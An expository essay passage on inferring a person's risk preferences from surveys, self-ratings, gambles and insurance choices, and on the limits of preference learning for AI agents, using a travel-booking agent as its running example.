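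So insensitivity to scope isn't inevitable. But this kind of scope test is easy to pass, because it requires only that the value rise by more than chance would explain. A survey can pass when people value a program ten times as large only 20% more, and its answers may still be useless as prices. The panel asked for an "adequate" response to scope, which is a better standard, but nobody can say what is adequate for birds without already knowing how much people care about each additional bird.

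### Changing the question

Answers to contingent valuation questions also depend on the format. In general surveys, close to a quarter of people answer "don't know" if the survey offers that option, but most of them give an opinion if it doesn't. Similarly, an agent that makes the traveler move a slider before she can continue could easily record a preference she doesn't have.

People also typically demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Hausman, in a second 2012 article called *Contingent Valuation*, lists this gap among the method's three long-standing problems, along with hypothetical bias and insensitivity to scope. Carson replies that the gap is about as large in markets as in surveys, and that prospect theory predicts it, because giving something up counts as a loss. Standard theory also allows a large gap when money is a poor substitute for the thing,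 as with a unique stretch of coast.

He explains differences between open-ended questions and votes another way. An open-ended question lets people make a point by naming a huge sum at no cost, while a vote at a fixed price doesn't. People with stable preferences could therefore answer the two differently.

These replies give more reason to trust the respondents than to trust any particular number they give. An agent might ask the traveler what she would pay to avoid a tight connection, or what discount she would want for accepting one. She may sincerely answer $30 to the first question and $70 to the second, but the agent still needs to know which number to use. It should probably match the question to the decision she actually faces, so if the tight connection is the cheaper default, it should ask what she would pay to switch.

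### Adding up the parts

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in an earlier *Contingent Valuation*, wanted a harder test than scope. If there are no market prices to compare with, they argued, the answers must at least be consistent with each other, and in particular they should add up:

value of A and B together = value of A + value of B once A is in place

Suppose people would pay $30 to save one bay, $30 to save another once the first is safe, and $35 to save both. Each answer looks reasonable, and the survey might pass a scope test, since people would pay more for two bays than for one. But the separate values add up to $60, so the value of two bays depends on whether the researcher asks about them separately or together. In 1994 Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed a test of whether the separate values add up to the combined value. In 2012 Hausman still expected surveys to fail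 it. He predicted that Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and a fictitious "Prince Andrew Sound" would together get about the same value as either one alone.

Carson accepts the logic of the test but doubts that anyone can run it fairly, because it is hard for the second group to imagine that the first bay is already safe and that they have already paid for it. He also points to an experiment in which students failed the same test with coffee and pizza, which is a good reason not to blame the failure on hypothetical questions alone. But whatever the cause, a total that depends on how somebody divides up the goods is a poor basis for a damage award.

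### A price or a sign of approval?

Critics suspect that several of these failures occur because people treat the survey like a charity collection. They decide whether they approve of the cause, then name a sum that feels suitably generous. That sum would be the same for one bay or two, and for 2,000 birds or 200,000. Arrow and colleagues note that the answers look like donations, with many people giving nothing and many others giving a sizable amount. The pleasure of giving, which economists call *warm glow*, may be real, but it isn't part of the loss that an oil company caused.

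Bishop (2018) disputes this account. He finds little evidence that warm glow explains why people give similar values to goods of different sizes, and argues that it could do so only in extreme circumstances. He also thinks valuation studies should count warm glow. Perhaps people find it hard to turn a concern into dollars. Under either explanation, an agent would be wrong to treat the answer as a price.

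Hausman concludes that contingent valuation should have "zero weight in public decision-making", and that respondents are largely inventing their answers. Carson thinks the big questions about reliability have been settled in the method's favor, and objects that leaving out a value usually means setting it to zero. Reviewers since then have mostly not sided with either. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answered Hausman's points one by one but described the debate as ongoing. An OECD review likewise describes the method as widely used and still controversial after thousands of studies.

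The evidence supports using these answers for comparisons more than for amounts. Market researchers had found that surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand, so Arrow and colleagues proposed valuing a few standard oil spills very carefully, then asking people whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less to them than preventing one of those. An agent could use a past booking in the same way. "Was this connection more worrying than the one in Denver?" is easier to answer than "What is it worth to you to avoid this?"

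### Paying for a smaller chance of death

With birds, nobody knows how steeply the value ought to rise. With small risks of death, the theory is much more definite. Suppose a survey finds that people would pay an average of $500 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $5 million for a change that saves one of them on average. Economists call this the *value of a statistical life*:

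value of a statistical life = willingness to pay / reduction in the chance of death

Governments can use the figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Under expected utility, willingness to pay should rise almost in proportion to the reduction. Let s be the chance of surviving the year and u(w) the utility of being alive with wealth w, and count death as zero. The most a person would pay for an increase of Δ in her chance of survival is the amount W for which

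(s + Δ)·u(w − W) = s·u(w)

If W is small compared with her wealth, this gives

W ≈ Δ·u(w) / (s·u′(w))

where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. Doubling Δ doubles W, because nothing else in the formula changes. Her 100,000th bird may matter less than her first, but her second 1-in-10,000 chance of staying alive should be worth very nearly as much as her first.

People's answers often aren't proportional to the risk. Carson names low-probability risks and programs with several benefits at once as the two main areas where surveys fail scope tests. Desvousges and colleagues had seen people struggle with questions about such risks, so their companion survey about oil-spill response centers left out the chance of a spill and described the share of the damage that the centers would prevent. Diagrams of the risk can help, but they don't guarantee a proportional answer.

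When the amount people would pay barely rises with the size of the risk, the estimated value of a statistical life depends largely on which risk the researcher asks about. If people would pay $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $600 to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000, the estimate is $5 million in one survey and $1.2 million in the other.

Prospect theory can explain part of this. With the 1992 median parameters, eliminating a risk of 2 in 10,000 removes only about 1.6 times as much decision weight as eliminating a risk of 1 in 10,000. But reducing a risk from 5 to 3 in 10,000 removes about twice as much as reducing it from 5 to 4. If a person's answers don't rise even in the second case, she probably hasn't taken in the numbers.

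The main alternative to surveys is wage data. If one job has an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death and pays $700 a year more than an otherwise similar job, the implied value of preventing one death is $7 million. According to a 2006 review that Carson cites, surveys give values of the same order of magnitude as wages, but smaller. That is mildly reassuring, and it is evidence against the idea that hypothetical answers are always too high. But wages are an imperfect standard, because workers may not know the risks, dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways that raise the pay, and the people who take them may mind danger less than most. The agreement between surveys and wages could therefore be partly luck, especially if the survey values depend on the size of the risk in the question.

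### Imaginary prizes and real ones

Laboratory gambles avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter can pay real money. In their price-list experiment, Holt and Laury had most people fill in the list for small cash prizes, then for much larger imaginary prizes, then for those larger prizes in cash, and then for the small cash prizes again. The larger prizes were 20, 50 or 90 times the small ones. At 90 times, the safer option paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9.

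Scaling up the imaginary prizes made little difference. People who imagined playing for hundreds of dollars chose much as they had for a few real dollars. They became much more cautious only when the hundreds of dollars were real. The usual sequence didn't include small imaginary prizes, so we can't tell from it whether hypothetical answers are accurate when the stakes are low.

Other economists objected that the order of the tasks could have produced some of the effect, since everyone had already filled in the list at one scale before seeing it at another. Holt and Laury agreed that this could bias the estimates and ran a new experiment in 2005 to address it. Real payment again made people more risk averse. Some studies by others found a small difference, and some found none.

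Hypothetical questions about losses are a greater concern for the patterns in prospect theory. Laury reports an experiment in which, with hypothetical payments, more than half of the people who avoided risk for gains sought it for losses, as the fourfold pattern predicts. With cash payments, the most common pattern was to avoid risk for both. People were still less averse to risk for losses than for gains, but a learner that assumes everyone will gamble on losses may be relying too much on answers about hypothetical payments.

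Replacing large hypothetical gambles with small real ones may not help the designer of an agent. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* points out that, on Holt and Laury's results, neither kind predicts choices at high real stakes well. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) compared both with high real stakes in the Allais paradox, the common consequence effect from 1953. Large hypothetical stakes came closer to behavior at high real stakes than small real stakes did. Violations of expected utility also became more common as the stakes rose, so they aren't just a result of people not caring about the outcome.

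Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing about AI agents, conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual choices. That seems too sweeping, given the results on the Allais paradox. Hypothetical answers can reproduce the pattern of real choices while getting the amount of caution wrong. The errors also go in different directions. A traveler may exaggerate what she would pay for insurance, because she doesn't actually have to pay it, and underestimate how nervous she would be with $900 of her own money at risk. Correcting for one error would make the other worse.

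### Tests an agent could borrow

Critics of contingent valuation have developed useful checks that a learning system could apply to one person's answers about prices and risks, regardless of how she describes herself in self-ratings or written instructions.

The simplest check is to vary the scope. The agent might ask the traveler what she would pay to cut the chance of a missed connection from 10% to 8%, and some weeks later what she would pay to cut it from 10% to 4%. A missed connection costs her eight hours, so the first change saves her about 10 minutes on average and the second about 29. If she says $20 both times, the agent has learned that she dislikes missing connections, but it shouldn't conclude that she values her time at $125 an hour, as the first answer implies, or at $42, as the second does. The time between the questions matters because people may make their answers consistent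 without meaning them. The NOAA panel opposed asking the same person about several sizes of damage for this reason. An agent with one user has no second group to ask, so it can only space the questions out and mix them with others.

Checking whether her answers add up would protect her from a more expensive mistake. Suppose she would pay $30 for cancellation cover, $30 for medical cover if she already had the first policy, and $35 for a package with both. An agent that asks about each policy separately would spend $60 on protection that she values at $35 as a package. If seat insurance, baggage insurance and a flexible fare were also on offer, the total could far exceed what she would pay for the whole package, even though she approved every item. The agent should ask about the whole package before it buys any part of it.

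Unlike most survey researchers, the agent can also attach real consequences to its questions. For example, it can ask, "This flight costs $35 more and halves your chance of missing the connection. Should I book it?" This is a yes-or-no question at a fixed price, and if she says yes, the agent charges her card. If one trip provides too few decisions, the agent could ask five such questions and tell her that it will pick one at random and act on her answer, as Holt and Laury did with the rows of their list.

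Even so, she may have a reason to misstate her preferences. Carson's argument for honest voting requires that an answer not affect later offers, and an agent that learns from her answers breaks this condition by design. If she trusts the agent to act for her, she has good reason to answer accurately. But if it belongs to a company that also sells the flights, she may turn down the $35 upgrade to keep the next quote low. According to Carson, people similarly understate how likely they are to buy when surveyed about products already on sale.

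## How far do different measures of one person's risk preference agree?

When the traveler calls herself cautious, she is rating herself rather than naming a price or choosing a flight, and the agent has to decide how much weight to give the rating. Researchers have compared such self-ratings with other measures of risk preference in hundreds of thousands of people, and the measures agree much less than they would if they all captured the same trait.

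Researchers measure risk preference in three ways. *Self-ratings* ask people how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in one part of life. *Frequency reports* ask how often they do particular risky things, such as drinking, smoking or gambling. *Behavioral tasks* give everyone the same choices, often for real money. Two examples are the Holt–Laury list and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which people decide how far to pump up a simulated balloon that may burst. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* (Zhang and Palma, 2022) used a version of the balloon task in which each pump earned a cent, but a burst balloon paid nothing. Pumping 64 times out of a possible 128 gave the highest average payoff, so anyone who stopped earlier was averse to risk.

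Zhang and Palma tested whether the pandemic had made Americans more cautious by comparing one group from February 2020 with three others from the weeks after the national emergency began. In the balloon task, men pumped less than before, while women didn't change. On questionnaires, women became more cautious about social risks and new experiences. When people picked one of six simple gambles, neither sex had changed. A researcher who used only one of these measures could have reported a change in men, a change in women or no change, depending on the measure. Each group had only about 80 people, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but much larger studies have found the same kind of disagreement.

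### The size of the disagreement

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far. It combines 33 long-running survey panels, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The same people answered the surveys repeatedly, so the researchers could estimate each measure's *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. They also estimated *convergent validity*, the degree to which different measures of supposedly the same trait agree.

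| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | Willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency reports | Alcoholic drinks in the last seven days | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioral tasks | Pumps in the balloon task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17. It was about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds, such as a self-rating and a behavioral task.

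A correlation of 0.1 is nearly useless for judging an individual. Suppose we pick two people at random and predict that the one with the higher self-rating will also take more risk in a task. If scores follow bell curves, we would be right about 53% of the time. With the average correlation between two self-ratings, 0.41, we would be right about 63% of the time.

The correlations behind these averages ranged from about −0.2 to 0.8 for particular combinations of measures. They were usually highest when both measures were of the same kind and dealt with the same part of life. Reliability also varied, especially among frequency reports, where it was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks.

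### How much of it is noise?

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even if they capture exactly the same trait. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, give the standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

An average self-rating has a reliability of 0.61 and an average behavioral task has one of 0.25, so the highest correlation the two could show is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, even if the underlying traits matched perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.1 therefore implies a corrected one of 0.1/0.39, or about 0.26. Noise lowers the correlation by more than half, but the correlation would still be weak without it.

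The corrected figure also applies to error-free scores, which no agent will ever have. A learner could reduce the error by repeating the measurement, but it would need about five independent runs of an average behavioral task to match the reliability of an average self-rating, even though most of the tasks already involve many choices and most of the self-ratings are a single question.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a person's bad mood affects their answers to both, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. The correction also treats repeated mistakes, such as a consistent misunderstanding of the task, as part of the trait.

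Bagaïni and colleagues tested the role of noise in another way, by asking why some pairs of measures agree better than others. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Whether the two measures were of the same kind explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same domain explained 11.2%. This is good evidence that noise isn't the main reason measures disagree, but noise could still lower agreement. If two traits would correlate at only 0.26 with perfect measurement, better measures can't raise their correlation by much, so reliability would explain little of the variation even if noise did lower agreement.

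For pairs of behavioral tasks, the correction divides their average correlation of 0.20 by their average reliability of 0.25, which gives 0.8. On this rough calculation, the tasks mostly measure the same thing, though unreliably. But *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) found much less agreement. In that study, 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a day completing 39 measures, including eight behavioral tasks. Scores on the tasks correlated at only 0.08 on average. When a smaller group repeated the tasks six months later, each task's correlation between the two sessions was between 0.29 and 0.63, which would put the corrected figure between 0.13 and 0.28. The researchers also ranked participants by risk-taking on each task, and participants' average ranks were close to what random ranking would produce.

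The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The survey panels' tasks were nearly all about money, while the Basel–Berlin study also used balloons, card games and a traffic test. Such tasks can measure things other than risk preference, including how quickly people learn and how well they handle numbers. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that the correlation between cognitive ability and risk taking varied widely across tasks, which they traced to how each task presented its choices. An agent that gave the traveler a gambling game during sign-up would therefore learn mostly how she plays that game. Fitting a choice model and comparing its parameters, such as r, doesn't solve the problem, because earlier studies found that these also agree poorly across tasks.

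### The case for asking people

Economists have traditionally distrusted self-ratings, because people lose nothing by rating themselves inaccurately. The best evidence for self-ratings comes from the *general risk question*, which asks people to rate themselves from 0, "not at all willing to take risks", to 10, "very willing to take risks". *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the answers of about 22,000 adults in a German household survey. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% of people chose 0.

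To check the question against behavior, interviewers visited another 450 people at home. They asked the general risk question, then 85 others, and more than 20 minutes later presented a list of 20 choices. Each choice was between a sure payment and an even chance of €300 or nothing, and the sure payment rose from €0 to €190 down the list. One participant in seven was paid according to one of their choices, drawn at random. People who had called themselves more willing to take risks required a larger sure payment to give up the gamble, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, height and many other characteristics. The long gap makes it less likely that people were trying to match their earlier answer.

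This result is compatible with the low correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues found. With 450 people, even a correlation of 0.15 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Self-ratings can therefore contain real information about gambling choices and still predict any one person's choices poorly.

Self-ratings did better outside the laboratory. The general question was the best all-round predictor of whether people held stocks, played sports, worked for themselves or smoked, but a question about the relevant part of life predicted each behavior better. Someone one standard deviation more willing to take career risks than an otherwise similar person was 43% more likely to be self-employed. The same difference in willingness to take financial risks was associated with a 34% higher chance of holding stocks, and in willingness to take health risks, with a 20% higher chance of smoking. A hypothetical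 question about investing €100,000 predicted stockholding but not smoking or self-employment.

These results probably make self-ratings look somewhat better than they are. The behaviors were also self-reported, and a smoker may call herself a risk taker *because* she smokes. *How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people do work out their ratings this way. The researchers asked 3,493 people in Germany the general question and what they had been thinking about when they answered. Most said their own experiences and behavior. They mentioned investments, relationships, traffic and careers most often, and seldom mentioned gambling.

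Arslan and colleagues see this as a strength. Like an economist, the person infers a preference from past choices, but she also knows the circumstances. A traveler may have booked a tight connection because she was willing to take the risk, because she made a mistake she regretted at once, or because it was the last seat home. Her booking history looks the same in each case. The reasons people gave were also informative. They were usually only about ten words long, but coders who read them made guesses that correlated at 0.27 with the actual ratings. If the traveler says she is cautious, the agent should ask what she has in mind.

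### Reasons to doubt a self-rating

The risks people remember may not be representative of their behavior. Of those who named a recognizable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and only 2% described one they had avoided. Avoided risks are probably harder to recall because nothing happened. The traveler may remember running through an airport and forget the ten times she chose the later flight. A booking agent that records the flights she viewed and rejected could remind her of them before asking for a rating.

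Self-image can also distort people's answers. In one of the two groups that Arslan and colleagues questioned, about 10% said they had thought about how they would like to be, or hadn't been thinking about themselves. Others may have done the same without admitting it. Someone applying to manage other people's money has an obvious reason to slant their answers, and a traveler whose employer can see her profile might too.

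People may also interpret the rating scale differently. A person who rates herself 3 must have some idea of what a 5 would be, and that idea may depend on whether her friends climb mountains or never leave home. Only a minority of respondents said they had compared themselves with others, which is mildly reassuring, but people can use a standard without noticing it. They also differ in what they consider risky, and one elderly respondent listed getting into the bathtub.

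The lack of a unit matters most when an agent needs a number such as r. Dohmen and colleagues estimated a conversion from the answers to their €100,000 question. For someone with no other wealth, a rating of 0 corresponds to an r of about 2.9, and each additional point lowers r by about 0.38, so the traveler's 3 would become an r of roughly 1.8. But under constant relative risk aversion, a person with no other wealth and an r of 1 or more would prefer one cent to a coin flip for $100 or nothing, because the formula makes the utility of having nothing infinitely low. Nobody who rates herself 3 means that she would take the cent. The investment question avoided this problem because its worst outcome was losing half the money. A self-rating can help an agent guess whether the traveler is more cautious than most people, but this conversion is no basis for choosing between two fares.

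### One trait or several?

One number may not be enough to describe a person's risk preference, even if she rates herself accurately. In the German survey, people rated their willingness to take risks in driving, money, sports, careers and health. The ratings typically correlated at about 0.5, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 60% of the variation among these five ratings and the rating of general willingness to take risks. That looks like one trait plus a good deal of variation between domains. But the questions used the same wording and the same scale, so anyone who tends to tick high or low numbers would have made the domains look more alike than they are.

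Psychologists often use a more concrete questionnaire, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), which Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) introduced in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*. People rate how likely they would be to take particular financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks, such as going without a seatbelt, having an affair, or choosing a more enjoyable but less secure career. In *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, Blais and Weber (2006) shortened the questionnaire and found that a typical person's answers varied about seven times as much across domains as people varied from one another. Some of this variation may exist because nearly everyone finds certain activities more tempting than others, and that part wouldn't show that a person who is bold for her age in one domain will be timid in another.

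Frey and colleagues separated what their 39 measures had in common from what was specific to each domain. Their statistical model, called a *bifactor model*, splits a person's score on each measure into parts:

score = a·R + b·F + remainder

R is a general willingness to take risks that can affect every measure, F is a trait that affects only a related group of measures, and the remainder includes noise. The weights a and b differ from measure to measure. The model has seven specific traits, for health, financial, recreational, traffic and occupational risks, impulsivity, and choices between lotteries. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which reused the results, reports that R accounted for 61% of the variance that the model could explain. R was also very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between sessions six months apart in a group of 109 people.

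This is fairly strong evidence for a general trait, but only for one that people can report. R came from self-ratings and also covered reports of real risks such as smoking. The behavioral tasks correlated at 0.06 with self-ratings and 0.03 with frequency reports, and a separate trait was needed to account for choices between lotteries. An agent that studied only how the traveler gambles might learn very little about R.

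### Insurance and retirement savings

The stakes in insurance choices are real and often large, which avoids two weaknesses of the laboratory evidence. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) studied 12,752 employees of the aluminum company Alcoa, which had introduced new benefit options in 2004. Employees chose their coverage for five kinds of insurance and decided how to invest their retirement savings. Within each domain, the options differed only in how much financial risk the employee kept. The researchers could therefore rank employees from most to least cautious in each domain, without assuming a particular utility curve, and check whether the same people were cautious in other domains.

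| Pair of choices | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and safe retirement investments | 0.06 |

Einav and colleagues adjusted for each employee's predicted and actual claims, because people who expect to be ill might buy generous health and drug coverage whatever their attitude to risk. The correlations fell only slightly. An employee's other insurance choices also predicted any given choice about four times as well as detailed demographic information did. These results support a common element in insurance decisions, but part of it could be a habit in how people choose benefits, since employees picked all the insurance from one worksheet during the same enrollment period.

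Employees who bought the most insurance were hardly more likely to hold safe investments in their retirement savings, although the link was somewhat stronger among older and better-paid employees. Both decisions involve money, so even a "financial" domain may be too broad for a learner to treat as a single risk preference.

Two measures can rank people in the same order but disagree about how risk averse each person is. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) used households' choices of deductible, the part of a loss that the household pays before the insurer does, to test whether households were equally risk averse about their cars and homes. It rejected that hypothesis, and many households seemed more risk averse about their homes. This result is compatible with the Alcoa rankings. If everyone were three times as risk averse about homes as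 about cars, the two rankings would match perfectly, but an r estimated from car insurance would badly mispredict choices of home insurance.

The conclusion about levels of risk aversion depends more on modeling assumptions. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum assumed that households know their true chance of a claim and maximize expected utility. If people overweight small probabilities and home claims are rarer than car claims, the same preferences could produce both the home and car insurance choices. Einav and colleagues allowed the overall level of caution to differ between domains, but a single degree of risk aversion could still account for all six choices in only about 30% of employees.

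Large differences in stakes can change the ranking too. *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose in two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking of households was stable across choices with similar stakes, but not when the stakes were very different, and differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. Seeing whether the traveler buys a $40 policy may therefore do little to help the agent predict how she would handle a possible $50,000 medical bill abroad.

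### Why someone might be careful with money and careless with time

Suppose the agent finds that the traveler insures every ticket but keeps booking tight connections. She may mind losing money more than losing hours. She may instead believe she rarely misses a connection, or her home airport may offer few flights with longer layovers. Her bookings could look the same in all three cases, but the agent should respond differently to each.

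Weber and colleagues tried to separate risk preference from perception. DOSPERT can also ask people how risky each activity seems and how much they would expect to benefit from it. A simple version of their analysis is

likelihood of doing it = a + b·(expected benefit) − c·(perceived risk)

where c measures how much a person is put off by risk as she perceives it. Suppose that for the traveler a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5. She gives a tight connection 6 for benefit and 2 for risk, and a nonrefundable hotel in hurricane season 4 for benefit and 5 for risk. The formula predicts a likelihood of 4.8 for the connection and 1.7 for the hotel. She looks bold about one and timid about the other, although c is the same for both.

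Weber and colleagues found that the differences between domains reflected perceived benefits and risks more than differences in attitude toward perceived risk. If that is right, much of what looks like a domain-specific risk preference is a set of beliefs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same people supplied all the ratings, and somebody who has already decided to go skiing may rate it as safer to justify the decision. Beliefs and preferences are also hard to separate in insurance choices, since people may want coverage because they dislike risk or because they face a lot of it. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that choices from suitably varied menus of plans can separate the two explanations, even without data on claims. An agent could ask the traveler how often she expects to miss a 45-minute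 connection. If she answers one time in fifty and the true figure is one in ten, her bookings reflect a mistaken belief and may not reflect any taste for risk.

Differences in opportunity mainly distort records of what people do. Bagaïni and colleagues give the example of car owners, who have more chances to drive dangerously than people without cars. Behavioral tasks have low reliability, but they remove this problem by offering everyone the same options. A booking agent can partly correct for it by recording every itinerary that was available when the traveler chose. The agent can then learn about a traveler's risk preference from a 45-minute connection if a two-hour one cost the same, but learns almost nothing if the short connection was the only way to get home that night.

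The best evidence that a person has different risk preferences in different domains would be a difference that remains when the options are the same and the odds are known. Zhu and colleagues describe a study by Xu and colleagues that comes close, using choices about money and medical treatment. People's risk preferences in the two domains correlated at 0.48 to 0.54. When the measurements were repeated later, they correlated with the earlier results at 0.46 to 0.61, about as well as the two domains correlated with each other. That leaves little room for separate preferences about money and medicine. If people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, though, a passing mood could have raised the correlation between domains. The specific traits in the Basel–Berlin study suggest more variation, but most of those measures didn't state the odds, so differences in perceived risk could explain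 some of it.

### What a learner can carry from one domain to another

The correlations limit how much an agent can learn about one domain from another. Suppose two domains correlate at ρ, scores follow bell curves, and the agent knows that the traveler is one standard deviation more cautious than average in one domain. Its best guess is that she is ρ standard deviations more cautious than average in the other, and the spread of plausible values shrinks to √(1 − ρ²) times its original size. The spread shrinks by 19% with the correlation of 0.59 between the two kinds of disability insurance, by 8% with the 0.40 between health and drug insurance, and by 0.2% with the 0.06 between health insurance and retirement investments.

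An agent can therefore reasonably use the traveler's choices about cancellation cover to inform its first guess about baggage cover, where the decision and the stakes are similar, but those choices should have very little influence on its guess about connections. It should also carry over how cautious she is relative to other travelers, since the typical level of caution can differ between the two decisions. An r estimated from insurance premiums shouldn't be used for a choice about hours.

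A person's general self-rating is a sensible starting point in a domain where the agent has no other evidence, because it weakly predicts many behaviors. A question about the decision at hand should predict better, judging by the results for smoking, stocks and self-employment. For example, the agent should learn more by asking "How willing are you to risk missing a connection?" than "Are you a cautious person?" An answer from last month should also be more useful than one from ten years ago, since Bagaïni and colleagues found that people's ratings matched their earlier ones less as the years passed.

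If Weber and colleagues are right, her aversion to perceived risk may be more consistent across domains than her choices are. The agent would then need to learn what she believes about the risks in each domain separately. Before booking a hotel in hurricane season, it could tell her the chance of a storm, explain what she would lose if one came, and ask whether that changes her mind. Her answer would be better evidence of whether she wants the hotel than years of her choosing tight flight connections.

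## What can be inferred from choices when the chooser may be irrational?

The agent often can't tell from the traveler's choices alone whether she dislikes a risk or has misjudged it, so it helps to tell her the chance of a storm. Even a single insurance purchase has several possible explanations, and what the agent should do next depends on which one is right.

### One purchase, three explanations

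Suppose she has $20,000 and pays $150 for medical insurance against a 1% chance of a $10,000 hospital bill. The average loss is $100, so she pays $50 more than that.

She may be strongly averse to risk. Under constant relative risk aversion with r = 2, her utility from having x dollars is −1/x. Going without cover is then exactly as good as having a sure

1 / (0.99/20,000 + 0.01/10,000) ≈ $19,802

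so the cover is worth about $198 to her. Any r above roughly 1.24 would lead her to buy it at $150.

She may instead be risk-neutral but overweight small probabilities. Giving a 1% chance any weight above 1.5% would be enough to explain her choice, and Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters give it a weight of about 4%. Or she may believe that the chance is 2%, which would make the average loss $200.

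If she is risk averse, the agent should buy the cover and look for other large losses she would want to insure against. If she is wrong about the odds, it should tell her the real ones, which may save her $150. If she overweights small chances, telling her the odds won't change her choice, and it is unclear whether she would want an agent to overweight them on her behalf.

| Explanation | Most she would pay for this cover | The same, once she knows the chance is 1% | Most she would pay to cover a known 10% chance of losing $1,000 |
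|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse, with r = 2 | $198 | $198 | $105 |
| Overweights small chances | $397 | $397 | $170 |
| Believes the chance is 2% | $200 | $100 | $100 |

An agent could separate these explanations in two steps. It first tells her that the chance is 1%. If she then drops the cover, she probably had the odds wrong. If she keeps it, the agent offers to insure her against a 10% chance of losing $1,000, also for $150. The risk-averse traveler refuses, because losing $1,000 out of $20,000 isn't bad enough to justify the price, while the one who overweights small chances accepts.

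But this works only because the agent considers just three explanations, one at a time. Someone with r = 1 who believes the chance is 1.1% would also pay about $152 for the original cover. She might also enjoy owning insurance, or she might want to lose money but be bad at choosing how to do it. The last explanation is implausible, but it is hard to identify anything in her behavior that rules it out.

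### Why any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nothing in her behavior does. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R is what she wants, and the *planner* p is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. Together they produce her behavior π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

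p(R) = π

The learner sees π and has to work out p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the learner knows π perfectly, so watching the chooser for longer would provide no new information.

Any reward function R, even one that rewards bankruptcy, fits her actual behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. Her behavior therefore rules out no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an agent does when it cannot rule out any reward function, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

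So far the mathematics is trivial. Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and they usually choose the simplest one. The paper's surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. No explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior. But three absurd explanations come very close to this minimum:

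- She wants nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she does it.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always takes the worst available action.

A program that already contains π needs only a few more lines to produce any of these, so they are all among the simplest explanations.

A fourth, more worrying explanation puts a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward function. If the traveler wants to keep her money and is fairly good at it, the reversed explanation is that she wants to lose her money and is equally bad at it. This predicts the same behavior, and the minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. A learner that relies on simplicity would therefore have no reason to protect her savings rather than waste them.

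The proof doesn't hold for every programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change what she will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify the size of every such effect. The conjecture is plausible, but even without it simplicity is a poor guide, because the true explanation and its reverse are almost equally simple.

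Which of these explanations is correct matters when an agent is supposed to choose better than the traveler would, for example by declining insurance that she would buy only by mistake. A system that only predicts or copies her can use any of them, because they all predict the same behavior.

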